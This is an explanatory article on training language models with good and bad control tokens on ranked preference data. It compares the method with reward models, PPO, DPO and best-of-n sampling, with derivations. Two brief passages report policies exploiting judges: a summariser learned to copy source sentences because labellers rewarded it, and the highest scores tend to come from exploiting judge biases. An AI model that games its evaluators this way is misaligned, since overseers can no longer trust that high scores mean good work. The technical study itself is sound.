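# Training language models with good and bad control tokens on ranked preference data

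## Ranked preferences, reward models and RLHF

Conditional training improves a language model using judgements of its outputs or another model's. Developers collect several outputs for each prompt, have people or a model judge them, put a control token such as good or bad in front of each one, and train on the labelled text as they would on any other text. When using the model, they supply the good token and let the model continue. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a better-known way to use the same judgements. It trains a second network to score outputs, then adjusts the language model until its outputs score well. Most arguments for conditional training compare it with RLHF, and they are hard to follow without knowing what each part of RLHF does.

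### Probability and cross-entropy

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of these:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, appends it and repeats. Whole responses have tiny probabilities (if each of 100 tokens has probability 1/2, the response has probability of about $10^{-30}$), so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

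Training chooses the model's parameters by maximum likelihood. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the principle with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. A fair coin would do that about 0.1% of the time. A coin with an 85% chance of heads would do it about 24% of the time, and no other value makes the result more likely, so 85% is the estimate. With language models, text takes the place of the tosses. Making the training text as probable as possible amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss,

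$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and each training step raises the probability of the token that actually came next at the expense of the others. When the data consists of prompts and responses, developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

What does a model become if this training succeeds? Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the training text. The expected loss then splits into two parts, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

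$$H(q, \pi) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first part, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(q/\pi)$ over text drawn from $q$. It measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when they match. Cross-entropy training therefore trains the model to match its data, including the proportions of good and bad answers. To get better answers than the data's average, one has to filter the data, change the loss or label answers as good or bad, as conditional training does.

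### From rankings to preference pairs

People find it easier to compare answers than to grade them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that labellers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. They asked each labeller to pick the best of four continuations of a text, because someone who has already read the prompt can judge a few more continuations with little extra effort.

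For OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a judgement of which is better. The ranking A, B, C, D yields AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, and nine responses yield 36 pairs. Many of these pairs share a response, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They avoided this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

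Converting a ranking into pairs loses information, because a pair records only which output was preferred, not by how much or whether it was any good. In the ranking above, B is the better output in two pairs and the worse one in a third. Labellers often grade the strength of a preference, but according to Lambert the grade is usually discarded. Meta added a margin term for it to the reward model loss for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

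The judgements are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In the 2019 project, each choice was among four options, so random guessing would give 25% agreement. The researchers on that project agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries of Reddit posts.

A language model can judge the answers instead of a person. The developer gives it the prompt, two answers and instructions for choosing between them. This is far cheaper than hiring people, but the model has its own biases. Lambert notes that judges such as GPT-4 favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own.

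### RLHF step by step

The InstructGPT recipe has three stages, and later versions of RLHF mostly vary its parts.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them with the cross-entropy loss. The resulting model follows instructions reasonably well, and the later stages build on it.

The second stage trains the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and trained what remained to output a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt and response. The rankings contain no numbers to imitate, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

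$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Equal scores mean an even chance; a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

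If the winner scores 3 points above the loser, the loss is about 0.05. If it scores 3 points below, the loss is about 3.05, and the gradient pushes the two scores strongly towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the loss, and a raw score of 2 has no meaning by itself. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' answers averaged zero.

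The trained reward model can score responses that nobody has ranked, which makes the third stage possible, but it predicts people's preferences imperfectly. In a cross-validation test, OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of labellers represented in their training data 72% of the time and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so a better fit may not have improved the predictions much.

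In the third stage the language model, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy, writes responses to about 31,000 further prompts. These need no human labels. The reward model scores each response, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy. For every token PPO estimates an advantage $A_t$, meaning how much better things turned out than expected, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

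The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The clip sets a token's gradient to zero once $\rho_t$ rises above $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if the advantage is negative. This limits how far one batch can move the policy, although PPO still has a reputation for instability.

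PPO keeps four networks running, each of them usually a large language model or an adaptation of one:

| Network | What it does | Do its weights change during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses; this is the model that developers want to improve | Yes |
| Reference | Supplies the fine-tuned model's original probabilities, for measuring how far the policy has drifted | No |
| Reward | Scores each complete response | No |
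| Value | Predicts at each token the reward still to come, as the baseline for the advantage | Yes |

A popular variant of PPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO still needs a source of rewards. Like PPO, it trains online, which means the model keeps producing new outputs as it learns instead of training on a fixed set, as in offline training.

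Labellers preferred answers from OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model's win rate against GPT-3, the share of comparisons in which labellers chose its answer, was 85%.

### The KL-regularised objective and its optimum

A policy that chases the reward alone soon finds odd text that scores well for no good reason. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

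$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and it preserves some variety in the outputs. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, since labellers judged only style and the penalty kept the text coherent. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

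This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write out the KL term and collect everything inside one logarithm. For each prompt the objective becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is at its largest, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

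So ideal RLHF reweights the responses that the reference model could write. Suppose there are only two responses, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the less likely one has a reward higher by 1. Its probability rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward.

Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so developers use PPO to approach the optimum, with varying success. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the ideal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. PPO fell well short of this estimate after two million training continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

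Even a perfect optimiser would reproduce the faults in the judgements it is trained on. The same project trained a summariser on 60,000 human labels, and the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases respectively. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Good and bad tokens derived from the same rankings would presumably teach the same habit, because the problem lies in the judgements rather than the reward model.

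### DPO and current practice

The best-known way to drop the separate reward model is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the optimum above. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable $Z(x)$ cancels, and the language model itself can take the place of the reward model in the loss:

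$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big), \qquad s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the score that the language model implies for a response: $\beta$ times the change in its log-probability since the reference model.

Training needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of pairs. Each step raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

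By 2026 preference training had become one of several training stages. In the September 2026 update of his book, Lambert describes recipes that begin with supervised fine-tuning, often on about a million mostly machine-written examples. These recipes use a large and growing share of their computing for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Some developers now train separate specialist models and distill their skills into one model. The Chinese company Moonshot used nine specialists in this way for Kimi K3.

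To train on preferences, open projects mostly use DPO or a variant of it on pairs that a strong model has judged. A few, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, don't judge each pair and instead take the preferred response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. Leading companies still keep their human preference data private as a competitive asset. Reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, but Lambert thinks the data and the starting model matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

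DPO removes two of PPO's four networks, the reward model and the value network, but it still needs a special loss, a frozen reference model and paired data. Conditional training uses the plain cross-entropy loss and adds the judgement to the text as a token the model conditions on. Can a label in the text replace the reward model?

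## Attaching good and bad tokens to ranked outputs

Before training can start, the developer has to decide which answers get which control token, because a ranking doesn't settle that by itself.

### From a ranking to training records

Suppose a labeller has ranked four answers to the prompt "Why does ice float?" The table shows the tokens each answer receives under three labelling rules.

| Rank | Answer | Best against worst | Good or bad within each pair | One token per rank |
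|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid. | good | good three times | first |
| 2 | Ice is lighter than water. | left out | good twice, bad once | second |
| 3 | Because it is cold. | left out | good once, bad twice | third |
| 4 | It doesn't. Ice sinks. | bad | bad three times | fourth |
| | *Number of records* | 2 | 12 | 4 |

Each record is one sequence that consists of the prompt, the control token, the answer and an end-of-response marker. The best-against-worst rule adds two records to the training file, one with the good token and the sentence about density, and one with the bad token and the claim that ice sinks.

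That rule gives a clear contrast but discards the middle of the ranking, which would be seven out of nine answers. A developer could label the top half good and the bottom half bad, but then the two answers on either side of the cutoff get opposite tokens even if they are nearly equal in quality.

The pair rule uses every comparison, so "Ice is lighter than water" appears three times, twice with the good token and once with the bad one. The mixed labels do no harm because cross-entropy training fits their proportions, so the answer becomes fairly likely after the good token and less likely after the bad one. An answer at rank $i$ of $K$ is the better answer in $K-i$ of its $K-1$ pairs, so a developer can get the same result on average by including each answer once per pass and labeling it good with probability $(K-i)/(K-1)$ and bad otherwise. This seems prudent because repeated responses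 made OpenAI's reward model overfit.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulation framework for methods that learn from human feedback, includes the pair rule as a baseline. For each preference pair, a script puts a positive token before the instruction and the preferred response, and a negative token before the instruction and the other response. The resulting dataset has two records per pair.

Using a separate token for each rank preserves the whole order but leaves fewer training examples for each token. The same token also means different things when rankings differ in length, since fourth out of four is the worst answer and fourth out of nine is a decent one. Converting ranks to fractions and grouping them into a few bands fixes this.

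All three rules compare an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the best of four terrible answers still receives the good token (or the token for first place). Applying a threshold to an absolute score avoids this, but if every prompt had the same threshold, the good token would partly reflect how easy the prompt was. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that positive feedback is much easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard coding task.

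### The loss and the generation step

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response, given the prompt and the control token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,c,\,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the control token, and the outer sum runs over all records. The inner sum covers the tokens of the response, including its end marker. The prompt and the control token are inputs only, so the developer masks them out of the loss. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses this form with a score in place of the control token.

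Training on a bad record raises the probability of its answer after the bad token, just as training on a good record does after the good token. No term in this loss directly penalises a bad answer. The model learns to write both kinds of answer, and only the control token separates them. A developer who deleted the bad answers would lose whatever else the model could learn from them, such as vocabulary, facts and the form of an answer.

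Masking the control token matters less than masking the prompt, but if the token follows the prompt and is not masked, the model also learns to predict how often answers to that prompt are good. This frequency is always one half under the pair rule, so there is nothing to learn. Under a threshold, the prediction would be an estimate of how easy the prompt is.

*AlpacaFarm* puts the token before the instruction, while Hu and colleagues put their score between the prompt and the response. If the loss covers only the response, both placements train the same conditional probability, that of the response given the prompt and the token. But information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only a token placed before the prompt can affect how the model processes the prompt.

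To use the trained model, a program adds the good token to the user's prompt in the same position as in training, then samples until the end marker. The user need not see the token. The model continues a sequence that, in the training data, would have been followed by a good answer. This basic procedure does not use the bad token.

### Labels for every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed account of the implementation in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They applied conditional training from the start of pretraining, using models with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of web text or Python code. They graded each piece of text with an automatic scorer, rather than using rankings, and used a threshold $t$ to turn the grade into a good or bad token.

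A web page can contain one insult among fifty harmless sentences. A label for the whole page would either condemn the harmless sentences or excuse the insult. Korbak and colleagues therefore split their documents into segments, sentences for prose and lines for code, and put a token before each one. They found that this worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. Their training objective is the log-probability of the full interleaved sequence,

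$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n),$$

where $x^i$ is a segment and $c^i$ its token. Unlike the masked loss for prompts and answers, it includes the control tokens, so the model also learns to write them.

Their thresholds were strict. For personal information and Python style, the reward was minus the number of violations per character and the threshold was zero, so a single violation made a segment bad. For offensive language, the reward was minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, so the listed threshold of 0.00056 only makes sense as an upper limit on that probability. They chose thresholds by comparing how much undesirable text the trained models produced and how far the models' output distributions were from GPT-3's.

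"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" left a random 1% of sentences without a token. This slightly improved general ability, measured by the KL divergence from GPT-3, and made behaviour only negligibly worse. The paper conjectures that text without control tokens is unfamiliar to a model that has seen a token before every sentence, and that a few unlabelled examples help with this.

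Pretraining from scratch needs no special treatment of the new tokens, because every token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the network, starts with random values. Adding tokens to an existing model is harder, because an embedding unlike any other can disturb a trained model. In their fine-tuning experiments, Korbak and colleagues started both new embeddings at the mean of all the others plus a little Gaussian noise, scaled by 0.01. Even so, behaviour and general ability both got noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. Many preference datasets are smaller than that, so this decline is a serious concern for short fine-tuning runs that add new tokens.

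To generate text, Korbak and colleagues gave the model the start-of-document marker followed by the good token. The model had learned to write control tokens, so it could also have produced a bad token halfway through and continued in that manner. For code, they usually blocked only the bad token, let the model write a good token before each new line, and deleted the good tokens afterwards. For prose, they set the probability of both tokens to zero at every step. A prose sample therefore has one good token at the start and none before its later sentences, which was rare in training. The unlabelled 1% may help here too, although they don't make that argument.

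With these details in place, conditional training cut undesirable text by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining.

### Tokens, numbers and words

Using two tokens, one for good answers and one for bad, is the easiest scheme to implement. The labels only need to put each answer on the correct side of a threshold, and each token gets plenty of examples. However, an excellent answer gets the same token as one that barely passed. Using more tokens preserves some of this difference. *Quark* (2022) sorts samples into quantiles by reward and gives each quantile its own token.

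Numerical scores allow finer distinctions than good and bad tokens. Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a reward model and used it to score about 100,000 samples. They standardized the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then wrote each score into the prompt. In one example, the user asks for advice on managing time. With a score of 5.00, the model gave a structured list of suggestions. With 0.00, it asked what needed doing, and with −5.00, it produced an unrelated request for Python code about differential equations.

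For their evaluation they always requested a score of 5.0, which is five standard deviations above average. Most of their samples scored between −2.5 and 2.5, so the model had to extrapolate from the trend in the data. Separate tokens don't allow this, because a token for "better than good" would have no training examples. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, instead recommends asking for a score that is high but that people still regularly achieve, arguing that the very highest scores tend to come from exploiting the judges' biases.

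Numbers also cause practical trouble because a language model receives 4.73 as a few tokens for the digits and the point, not as a quantity. The rewards 5.00 and −5.00 may differ by one token. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents software for feeding numerical rewards to GPT-2 and GPT-J, and describes discrete tokens as the easier method. A forum discussion of Korbak and colleagues' preprint also includes a warning that numerical rewards need care with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

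Plain words need no new embeddings, and a pretrained model has already learned how they are used. *Chain of Hindsight* (2023) uses the word "Good" as the cue at generation time. Pretraining data contains many reviews and school reports that use this word, so the model has less to learn in fine-tuning. But "good" also occurs in ordinary text, and the model has to distinguish its use as a cue from its other uses.

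Control tokens can also name the source of an answer. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared, roughly 6,000 of them with GPT-4 and the rest with GPT-3.5. They had no preference labels, so they assumed that GPT-4's answers were better on the whole. Each conversation's template named the model family that wrote the answers, and at inference they used the GPT-4 template. This avoids having to rank individual answers, but it puts GPT-4's mistakes in the good class and GPT-3.5's best answers in the bad one.

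### Control codes and return conditioning

Conditional training has two ancestors, one in text generation and one in reinforcement learning.

The text generation branch is older than preference training for chatbots. Korbak and colleagues trace it to papers from 2017 onwards. Its best-known example is *CTRL*, a Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained it on 140 gigabytes of text and began every sequence with a control code identifying the text's source. The loss is ordinary next-token prediction with the code as an extra input. Given an opening about a knife, the model wrote a frightening story after the horror code and a satisfied customer's review after the reviews code.

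The review code could also take a rating. With a rating of 5.0 the model praised a hair product, and with 1.0 it complained about a flimsy phone case. These ratings resemble good and bad tokens, but they measure the quality of the product, and a one-star review can be excellent writing. Using control codes to improve a model requires labels that measure the quality of the text itself.

Keskar and colleagues also used the model to guess the sources of passages. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$, so a model that can generate text from a code can also estimate which code best fits a given text. The same calculation would turn a model with good and bad tokens into a rough grader of answers.

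The other precursor is *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019), which proposed making the reward an input. Standard reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict rewards and then choose actions that should earn more of them. In Schmidhuber's approach, the agent receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and ordinary supervised learning trains it to output actions that fit the command.

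The commands come from past behaviour. If the agent earned 7 points in 20 steps, those steps become a correct demonstration of how to do so. Every stretch of a run yields an example, so a run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million. Schmidhuber also describes commands to earn more than a given amount, which the agent learns from every stretch that exceeded it. A good token defined by a threshold is a command of this type. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version that beat some traditional algorithms on some tasks.

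*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the architecture behind language models. It represented each recorded run of a game or simulated robot as a repeating sequence of return-to-go (the sum of all rewards still to come), state and action. A GPT-style network learned to predict the actions. As in the masked loss for answers, the returns and states served only as inputs; predicting them too did not improve performance. When running the model, the operator sets the first return to the desired total. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned and uses the remainder as the next return.

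Their example is finding the shortest path through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for each step until the goal. The training data contains only random walks, but some of these happen to reach the goal quickly from some point, so they have high return labels from there. When given the highest return attainable at each point, the trained model produces shortest paths, even if no single walk in the data followed them from start to finish.

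The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on simulated robot tasks, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning, then a leading method for learning from fixed data, averaged 63.9. The two methods had similar scores on three of four Atari games, but on the fourth, Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored 15 and Conservative Q-learning scored 104.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether conditioning did more than copy the best runs by training a plain imitator on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. Where data was plentiful, the imitator often did as well as the Decision Transformer. On one walking task, the imitator trained on the top 10% scored 78.8 and the Decision Transformer scored 74.0. But finding the right percentage required testing each one in the environment, whereas they trained the Decision Transformer only once, on all the data.

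Language models need only a simplified version with one token at the front, because labellers judge a response once, when it is complete, and there is no running total to update. *Quark* cites both the Decision Transformer and control codes as inspirations, and treats each response as a single action with a single reward.

### Why some authors call it reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning refers to both a problem and a family of algorithms. The problem is to learn good behaviour from evaluations rather than from examples to copy. Conditional training addresses this problem because it uses evaluations as input, but its algorithm is supervised. The model generates nothing during training, and no gradient pushes it towards a higher reward.

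Wang and colleagues make the most explicit case for the reinforcement learning label. They start from the KL-regularised objective of RLHF and replace the reference model with $\pi_c$, the distribution of responses in each class of their data. The optimum has the familiar form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x, c)\; e^{\,r_c(x, y)/\beta}$$

Their reward is 1 for every GPT-4 response and a smaller constant for every GPT-3.5 response. Once $c$ is fixed, all responses have the same reward, so the exponential factor is a constant, normalisation cancels it, and $\pi^*$ equals $\pi_c$. Although reinforcement learning motivates the method, the solution is just to imitate each class separately, with the conditioning telling the model which class to imitate. The reward remains only as a weight in the loss, which makes each of the scarce GPT-4 conversations count for more.

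Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general as Bayesian inference that conditions a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. On that view, RLHF is one way to condition a model, and training on text with quality labels is a more direct way.

Because the method has many origins, it also has many names. Korbak and colleagues call it conditional training. Others call it conditional supervised fine-tuning, conditional alignment (Hu and colleagues), binary reward conditioning (*AlpacaFarm*), decision-transformer alignment, goal-conditioned supervised learning or simply conditioning. Some also call it "conditional reinforcement learning", but the origin of that name for this method is unclear. The most similar name with a clear source is Conditioned-RLFT (conditioned reinforcement learning fine-tuning), which Wang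 and colleagues introduced in September 2023.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese family of open models, uses a similar name, "conditional online RLHF", for a quite different method built around a conditional reward model. The team wanted a single reward model to judge conversation, poetry, code and mathematics by different standards. They gave it a different system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the input) for each kind of preference, and trained it on up to 2.4 million preference pairs.

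That condition determines which standard the judge applies. The judge still outputs a single score for each response, and PPO still optimises the language model against that score using its usual four networks. The language model never receives the special system prompt, during training or use. In conditional training, by contrast, the language model receives a label indicating how good the answer is.

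## What a model conditioned on the good token learns

Cross-entropy training makes a model match its data, so a perfectly trained model given a prompt and the good token produces each response as often as it occurs among the good records for that prompt. By Bayes' rule, this frequency is proportional to the probability that the response was generated for the prompt times the probability that it was then labelled good.

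The result is the distribution that training aims at, and an actual run may not reach it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, recommend separating the choice of target distribution from how well training approximates it, because a method can fail at either one.

### Bayes' rule

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the source distribution, meaning the probability that whatever wrote the ranked outputs gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$ be the chance that this response receives the good token. Then

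$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

Conditioning on the good token multiplies a response's probability by how often that response earns the token, divided by the share of all responses to the prompt that earn it. If that share is 20% and a response earns the token 60% of the time, its probability triples. A response that earns the token less often than average becomes less likely.

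*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* derives this formula for feedback written in words and proves that it is the optimum of maximum-likelihood training. The optimum doesn't depend on how common each kind of feedback is, as long as each kind occurs. A developer with nine bad records for every good one could therefore repeat all the good ones several times without changing the optimum.

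The paper also connects the formula to RLHF. The KL-regularised optimum is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which reduces to the Bayes formula when the reference model is the source, $\beta$ is 1 and the reward is $\log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$. Perfect conditional training thus solves an RLHF problem in which the labelling rule fixes both the reward and the strength of the KL penalty.

With unlimited data and an exact fit, a model conditioned on the good token would be identical to one fine-tuned on the good responses alone, with no tokens, so the bad responses would have no separate influence on what it learns. Any advantage over discarding them must come from the limited data and inexact fit of real training, where one set of parameters learns from both kinds of record, or from also using the bad token when generating.

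### Pairs and best-of-two sampling

For preference pairs, suppose that both responses are independent draws from the same source. Define $w$ as a response's chance of beating a random rival:

$$w(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

Under the pair rule this is also the response's chance of receiving the good token, and $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ is always one half, so

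$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) = 2\,q(y \mid x)\,w(y \mid x), \qquad p(y \mid x, \text{bad}) = 2\,q(y \mid x)\,\big(1 - w(y \mid x)\big)$$

The average of the good and bad distributions is the source distribution. The ratio of good to bad is $w/(1-w)$, so the log-odds of good against bad are a score for the response.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) derives the good-token half of this result for fine-tuning on preferred responses. The result doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model, under which A must beat C 77.8% of the time if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The preferences can even be cyclic. If three equally common responses beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, each has $w = 1/2$ and the good token doesn't change their probabilities.

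Suppose the judge always picks the better response and no two responses are equally good. The good record is then the better of two draws from the source, so the good-conditioned model reproduces best-of-two sampling with a single draw. Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way to improve outputs without training, draws $n$ responses and returns the one that a judge or reward model rates highest. Its well-developed theory applies directly here.

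Let $u$ be the fraction of the source's responses that are worse than a given one. For random responses from the source, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and with a perfect judge $w = u$. The good token therefore multiplies a response's probability by $2u$. The win rate against the source is

$$\int_0^1 2u \cdot u \, du = \frac{2}{3}$$

One can also see this without the integral. Draw three responses, give two to the good-conditioned model, which keeps the better one, and leave the third to the source. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so the model wins two times in three. The KL divergence from the source is

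$$\int_0^1 2u \log(2u)\, du = \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.19$$

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Best-of-two's win rate of 66.7% is close to the highest possible for so small a change from the source. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that the distribution with the highest win rate at each KL divergence is the source multiplied by an exponential function of $u$. At 0.193 nats, their formulas give a maximum win rate of 67.6%. RLHF would also produce this distribution at its optimum if the reward were $u$, which is why Gui and colleagues describe best-of-$n$ as essentially RLHF with a transformed reward.

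These figures assume that the source rarely produces the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that in general they are upper bounds. The gap between the bounds and the true values is negligible for long answers, but it can be large for a question like "What is the capital of France?", because most of the sampled responses are identical and choosing between them has no effect.

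### Longer rankings and thresholds

If only the best of $K$ responses gets the good token, the factor becomes $K u^{K-1}$. The same integrals then give a win rate of $K/(K+1)$ and a KL divergence of $\log K - (K-1)/K$. In the ice example, the rule that labels only the best and worst answers and the rule that gives each rank its own token both have this effect.

Under the pair rule, ranking more answers does not improve the target. Each pair within a ranking is still a pair of draws from the source, and an answer at quantile $u$ beats a fraction $u$ of the other answers on average, however many there are. A ranking of nine answers turned into 36 pairs therefore still trains a best-of-two model. The extra pairs only make the estimate of $w$ more accurate.

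Other rules label several answers good. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) derive the distribution that results from selecting the top $m$ of $N$ attempts in *PrefPI*, a method for adapting robots to their users' preferences. Selection multiplies each attempt's probability by its chance of being selected divided by $m/N$, so the probability can grow by a factor of at most $N/m$. In their simulated experiments, they select the top 40% of 40 attempts, so the limit is 2.5.

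If a share $s$ of the source's responses passes a fixed threshold, the good token multiplies the probability of each passing response by $1/s$ and removes the rest. Beirami and colleagues analyse the equivalent procedure of sampling until a response passes, and find a win rate of $1 - s/2$ and a KL divergence of $\log(1/s)$. The table applies these formulas to several labelling rules, assuming a perfect judge and no repeated responses.

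| Answers that receive the good token | Factor on probability at quantile $u$ | Largest factor | Win rate against the source | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of each pair | $2u$ | 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| Top two of four | $6u^2 - 4u^3$ | 2 | 70% | 0.30 |
| Above the source's median | 2 if $u > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 2 | 75% | 0.69 |
| Best of four | $4u^3$ | 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Best of nine | $9u^8$ | 9 | 90% | 1.31 |
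| Above a threshold that 10% pass | 10 if $u > 0.9$, otherwise 0 | 10 | 95% | 2.30 |

The median threshold moves the model further from the source than best-of-four does, but wins less often. This is because it treats all responses above the cutoff alike and uses KL divergence to eliminate those just below it. A token for a band of scores has a similar weakness. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that conditioning on fixed bands can amount to imitating each band's responses, which limits improvement beyond their average quality.

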